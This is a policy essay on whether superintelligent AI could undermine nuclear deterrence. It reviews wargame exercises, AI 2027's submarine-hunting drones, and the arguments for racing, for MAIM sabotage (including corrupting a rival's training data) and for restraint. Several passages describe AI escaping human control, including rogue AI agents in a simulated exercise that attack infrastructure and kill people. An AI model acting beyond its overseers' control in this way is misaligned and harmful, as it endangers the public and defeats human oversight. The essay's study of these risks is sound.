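The players' main disagreements depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought it would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried most about AI's safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

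In four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise in 2025, players faced a simulated cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Before they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, they proposed incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. An attack by China might require military preparations around Taiwan, whereas a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with Beijing. Players wanted better ways to identify an attacker, more resilient infrastructure and a prepared response plan.

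Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had 11 analysts and only one person with government experience. The results are therefore only partial evidence of how officials would behave.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

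An exercise shows how officials react to a premise without testing whether it is true. If a facilitator tells the players that AI has located every Chinese submarine, their decision may reveal whether they would trust such a report, but it provides no evidence that AI can find submarines. Similarly, the Two Moonshots players had to act on their existing beliefs about whether AGI gives its first owner a lasting advantage, because the exercise could not settle the question.

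The way an exercise presents a crisis can also affect players' decisions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis that abstract, computer-assisted wargames lead to more escalation because they hide the death and suffering war causes. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which simulates nuclear crises between fictional states, notes that AI models can now play such games thousands of times. Repetition gives researchers more data about how the players behave, but it doesn't test whether the weapons would work, because the designers have already decided that they do.

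### A checklist applied to submarine-hunting drones

These methods suggest five questions to ask about any forecast of a decisive weapon. *AI 2027* provides an example, a few thousand undersea drones that would tail nuclear submarines and attack them all at once.

1. How far is the weapon from anything already demonstrated? With 3,000 drones instead of the 1,000 in the earlier search example, a 95 percent chance of finding a given submarine would take about two days at a detection range of 10 kilometres, or three weeks at one kilometre. Public evidence that small drones can detect a quiet submarine at the longer range, and then stay with it, is lacking.
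2. What is the rival's cheapest response, and would the weapon survive it? The rival could release decoys, keep its submarines in defended waters and destroy drones that came near. If only a third of the drones survived, the attacker would need three times as many.
3. What happened in similar cases, including the failures? The US Navy's tracking of noisy Soviet submarines is a real precedent, but it never made a splendid first strike possible.
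4. Could outsiders prove the forecast wrong? The scenario's arms race reaches this stage by about 2029, but a navy would keep such drones secret. A better forecast would predict something visible beforehand, such as a public trial in which a drone follows a quiet submarine for a month.
5. Which parts depend on human decisions? An exercise could explore whether officials would order the attack, or how they would react if they found a foreign drone following their own submarine. It couldn't show whether the drones would keep up.

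These answers make the drones look more plausible than Teller's X-ray laser did in 1984, because navies have followed missile submarines before. The drones still look less plausible than the atomic bomb did in 1941, because they depend on sensors that nobody has publicly demonstrated and face an opponent who can respond.

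## How the scenarios are used in policy arguments

Writers have defended three different policies on the premise that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive strategic advantage, including the ability to disarm its nuclear rivals. A government could try to build it first, sabotage any rival that came close, or negotiate an agreement that nobody will try. These writers disagree about what rivals would do and how safely anyone could build such a system, and the survival of nuclear deterrence would affect each argument differently.

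### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the case for racing but set it out more clearly than most of its supporters. The two philosophers find four premises:

- Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
- A state that controls AGI while its competitors don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
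- Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

Aschenbrenner accepts all four in Situational Awareness and adds that a long lead would give a country time for safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months at a dangerous moment to make sure it could control its AI, but with a two-month lead it could not. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see the value of a few months' lead and be too tempted to break the treaty. He wants the United States to win and then enforce safety rules on everyone else, as it did with nuclear non-proliferation.

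Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is less certain that deterrence would fail. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he suggests that powerful AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or launch cyberattacks on the satellites that detect missile launches. He accepts that all of this may be infeasible but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

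He also describes ways to defeat a nuclear state without disabling its warheads. Surveillance and propaganda might let an attacker take over a country so gradually that there would never be a clear moment for a nuclear response. Or an attacker might invade with a swarm of drones, betting that the victim would not start a nuclear war in response.

Amodei argues that only comparably powerful AI could provide countermeasures, and that the leading state might keep pulling ahead because each generation of AI helps to build the next. The first claim is plausible for drones and cyber defence, but less so for netting, decoys and random movement, which a state can use with mediocre AI. He proposes denying China advanced chips and the tools to make them. Democracies could then use part of their lead to develop AI more carefully.

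If deterrence survives, the leader in the AI race gains no decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because it still has to fear retaliation. A nuclear-armed country that lost the race could end up with less wealth and influence, but it would probably keep its independence.

Some of the case for racing would remain even if nuclear deterrence survived. Amodei also worries that governments will use AI to repress their own people, and he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away. Aschenbrenner's safety argument would be weakened more, because if coming second were not fatal, the United States could slow down whenever it needed to, with or without a lead.

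### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that rivals would let any state achieve dominance through AI. They argue that a rival would attack the leading state's AI project pre-emptively if it expected that state either to dominate it or to lose control of its AI. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

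The attacks would escalate in stages. Spies would first gather information about the project. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt its training data so that the finished AI performed poorly. If that failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think building underground to avoid these attacks would be impractical, because it would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

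*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) opposes a Manhattan-style project to build superintelligence, arguing that China could see it from space and would not wait for it to succeed. The paper expects rival states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage such projects, and it proposes making this standoff safer by putting data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each kind of attack means, and allowing inspections. Its model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles.

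In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates the probability of each.

| Claim | Delaney's odds |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | About 60% |
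| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent, though the figures are one person's judgement.

For MAIM to work, China's leaders would have to believe that their nuclear weapons still deter the United States but soon won't. If they expected the weapons to survive American superintelligence, they would have much less reason to attack American data centres. Deterrence would also have to hold throughout the standoff, because Washington would back down mainly out of fear of nuclear war. China's leaders could reasonably hold both beliefs, though perhaps only for a short time. One argument Delaney lists against the first claim in his table is that neutralising a nuclear arsenal would be very difficult, possibly even for an early superintelligence.

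China would also have to know when to act. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive traces of a secret Soviet nuclear test. No comparable trace would reveal that an AI was nearly superintelligent, and both Sputnik and DeepSeek surprised American observers. Delaney adds that the United States could expand its projects so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. However, threats can work without a precise limit. A Russian pilot doesn't know exactly what would make NATO shoot him down, and that uncertainty encourages caution.

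Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the standoff would last. As chips and algorithms improved, developers could eventually advance AI without huge data centres, which would leave rivals with no obvious target. If companies improved their security enough to stop sabotage and hacking, missile strikes would be the only option left. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might therefore want AI companies to have weaker cybersecurity than they could. That conflicts with another aim of Hendrycks and colleagues, to keep terrorists from stealing the same AI.

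### The case for restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it. They argue that the same assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous.

One argument is that a race for AI-enabled military dominance could lead to war. A rival might accept the risk of a limited attack on American data centres and chip factories if the alternative was permanent vulnerability. The United States could avoid that danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they could win. But if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, there would be no race. Secrecy is unlikely because the project would need so much electricity, equipment and staff. And a race that China thought it could win would be too close to leave any time for safety.

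Racing also makes it harder to keep control of the AI. A decisive system would have to improve too fast for any rival to catch up, which would leave its makers very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

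If nuclear deterrence survives, the prediction of war is weaker, because rivals would have less to fear. But the main reason for racing to build advanced AI would also be weaker, so a government could hold back at less risk. The case for restraint therefore depends less than the case for other policies on whether AI can disarm a nuclear power.

It does depend on whether states can trust each other. Suppose each of two states either races or holds back. Let N be a state's payoff if both hold back, U its payoff if it races alone, R if both race and V if it holds back alone. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

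q × (N − U) > (1 − q) × (R − V)

The authors use different illustrative payoffs, and the last column of the table applies the formula to them.

| | N | U | R | V | Restraint is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revision | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never (the choices tie if the rival is certain to hold back) |
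| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | q is above about 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both sides race because of the catastrophic risks. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because a slight lead might not be decisive and rivals could steal the leader's AI. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But with these numbers, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better whenever the rival might race. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that cooperation has its own benefits. If those benefits raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, restraint would be better whenever the chance of the rival holding back was above 50 percent. They caution readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

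Supporters of racing can reply that no government could check whether its rival was holding back. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI, because such a project would not be part of the wider economy. This is doubtful, because AI companies sell access to highly capable models, and the same data centres can train new models and serve customers.

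### Counting the risks that racing adds

Amodei's remark about the stakes is an expected-value argument, which multiplies the size of a loss by its probability. Even a small chance that a country would lose its independence by holding back can justify very expensive precautions. But the same reasoning also applies to small chances of disaster from racing.

Katzke and Futerman give an example that at first favours racing. The United States believes that developing superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10 percent risk.

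That comparison leaves out the chance that racing starts a war and the chance that China wins anyway. The total risk from racing is

1 − (1 − L)(1 − C)(1 − W)

where L is the chance of losing control, C the chance that China still gets there first and W the chance of a catastrophic war. If racing cut C from 20 to 5 percent and L stayed at 10, the total without war would be 14.5 percent. A 7 percent chance of war would raise it above the 20 percent risk from holding back. If haste also raised L to 15 percent, a 1 percent chance of war would be enough.

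Deterrence changes the comparison even more. If there were a 90 percent chance that American nuclear weapons would still deter a China with superintelligent AI, and a 10 percent chance that China would lose control of that AI, the risk from holding back would fall from 20 percent to about 4 percent. That is well below the 10 percent risk of losing control from racing.

These numbers are invented, and other reasonable values would favour racing. If China were certain to race whatever the United States did, much of the danger of losing control would exist even if the United States held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this objection but reply that no rival is certain to race, and that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely.

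The calculation also treats human extinction and Chinese domination as equally bad. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times that.

### Why the scenarios persuade

The claim that some unspecified invention will defeat nuclear deterrence can't be refuted. Amodei agrees that democracies should protect their nuclear forces better, but says they can't assume this will work, because they don't know what powerful AI will be able to do. This caution is sensible, but unknown inventions might also help protect those forces, for example by hiding submarines. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says the most common mistake about AI is to underrate it, and the second most common is to imagine "godlike" systems that are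 certain to be capable of anything.

Few people know both AI and military technology well, so readers often have to trust someone else about one of them. Amodei mentions submarine detection in half a sentence without discussing how sound travels through seawater. Stefanick knows submarine detection in detail, but assumes the major powers will improve their technology at roughly the same rate. People who expect an intelligence explosion reject that assumption.

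Some advocates also have money at stake. Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder, and others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund that bets on AI, and Schmidt has backed a maker of military drones. But companies that want to sell chips to China would profit if governments ignored these warnings. These interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

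Stories can also make an unlikely event feel probable. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. Other forecasters estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the break. A month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027* can have the same effect, since each added detail makes the story easier to believe even though it lowers the chance that the whole story will come true.

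Fiction has influenced security policy before. In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan asked his top general whether it could really happen. The general told him the risk was greater than he had expected, and the following year Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers.

### *A House of Dynamite*

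Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite* (2025) started a public argument about missile defence. In the film, the United States fires two interceptors at a single nuclear missile of unknown origin heading for Chicago, and both fail. An official gives each interceptor a 61 percent chance of success, and the defence secretary complains that $50 billion has bought a coin toss.

Bloomberg obtained an internal memo in which the Missile Defense Agency prepared Pentagon leaders for questions about the film. The agency wrote that the interceptors had a 100 percent success rate in tests for more than a decade. The screenwriter, Noah Oppenheim, publicly disagreed, saying the experts he had consulted described a much less reliable system.

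Both sides could cite real tests. The system has succeeded in 55 percent of all its tests, which is close to the film's figure, while the agency was counting only the latest four, all of which succeeded. Four successes are weak evidence that the system is perfect, because a system that worked only 47 percent of the time would still pass four tests in a row about one time in 20.

The film is also selective. If each interceptor has a 61 percent chance of hitting, two would both miss about 15 percent of the time, and four would all miss about 2 percent of the time. But the film's missile carries no decoys and arrives alone, which makes it easier to stop than a serious attack. The film led many people to ask how well the defences work, but its plot isn't evidence about that, and neither are stories in which AI makes the defences perfect.

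### What has reached governments

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The case for racing had thus reached an official body, though one that can't spend money or make policy. Katzke and Futerman wrote the following month that the idea had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. Most policymakers in Washington wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

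Decisive weapons came up in the Senate in March 2025. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a subcommittee of the Armed Services Committee that AGI might do five things:

- produce a sudden "wonder weapon";
- shift the balance of power more gradually, in favour of the states that adopt it best;
- help non-experts build dangerous weapons;
- act as an independent power beyond human control;
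- make the world less stable as countries race to build it.

Mitre, a vice president at RAND, gave a narrower example of a wonder weapon than Aschenbrenner's. He described a "splendid first cyber strike" that would leave the victim unable to retaliate by cyber means. He didn't claim that AGI would disarm a nuclear power. He also noted that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. In a video that accompanied the testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to prepare for a Chinese breakthrough.

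In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, his colleagues Chorev and Predd (2025) similarly argue that officials should plan for a crisis whether or not they are optimistic about AI's prospects. Such planning commits a government to much less than racing does.

Officials have since used similar language. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance said on a New York Times podcast that he had read *AI 2027* and worried that China might not stop if the United States paused. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which says it is "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. In November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, in an order that compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. In December Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to study future AI, including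 AGI.

These documents show that the American government wants to lead in AI and has begun to plan for AGI, but none argues that AI will let the United States disarm Russia or China. Governments also want to lead in AI for economic and conventional military reasons, so talk of winning an AI race is poor evidence that officials accept the nuclear scenarios.

The influence of particular authors is harder to establish. Aschenbrenner's essay has reportedly been influential in Washington, and Vance had clearly absorbed part of the case for racing, but neither shows that a scenario changed a decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Amodei was urging policymakers to treat powerful AI as possibly the most serious national security threat in a century, but this does not show whether anyone acted on his advice. Better evidence would be an internal memo, a budget request or an official's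 account that traced a decision to fear of losing the nuclear deterrent.

### Dangers created by belief alone

A state can act as if it were vulnerable even when it isn't. Mitre warned the Senate that beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology itself, and could lead countries to build more weapons or strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly write that the mere impression that a rival can find a state's nuclear forces might be enough to undermine deterrence.

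The most likely response is a larger arsenal. If Chinese planners expected 20 percent of their 620 warheads to survive an attack, they would count on 124 for retaliation. If fear of American AI cut their estimate to 5 percent, they would need 2,480 warheads to have the same number left. American planners would see four times as many warheads and might not believe the purpose was defensive.

Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961 American intelligence had reduced its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although domestic politics and rivalry between the armed services also drove the build-up.

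A government that feared for its command network might let more people launch nuclear weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower secretly gave some senior commanders that authority in the late 1950s, in case an attack cut them off from him. If 12 commanders had the authority, and each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of using it by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in a decade would be about 11 percent. The government would run that risk even if its rival could not disable the network.

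Fear can also make a government mistake ordinary events for an attack. In 1981 Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear strike and ordered their spies to look for signs of one, including lights left on late in government buildings. When NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in November 1983, some Soviet aircraft in eastern Europe went on alert. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war, but NATO was not planning to attack.

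Amodei recognises that differing beliefs about whether deterrence still works could themselves be destabilising. Critics think arguments like his add to that risk, because rivals can read them too. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that American calls for "robust military superiority", a phrase from one of his earlier essays, give China and Russia a clear reason to worry. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to his 2026 essay, argues that only international cooperation can keep AI from making war worse.

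Washington would find it hard to reassure a rival that feared being disarmed. To show that it couldn't find China's mobile launchers, it would have to reveal what its sensors and software can do. That would help China hide the launchers, and Beijing might still suspect that the United States was holding back its best system.
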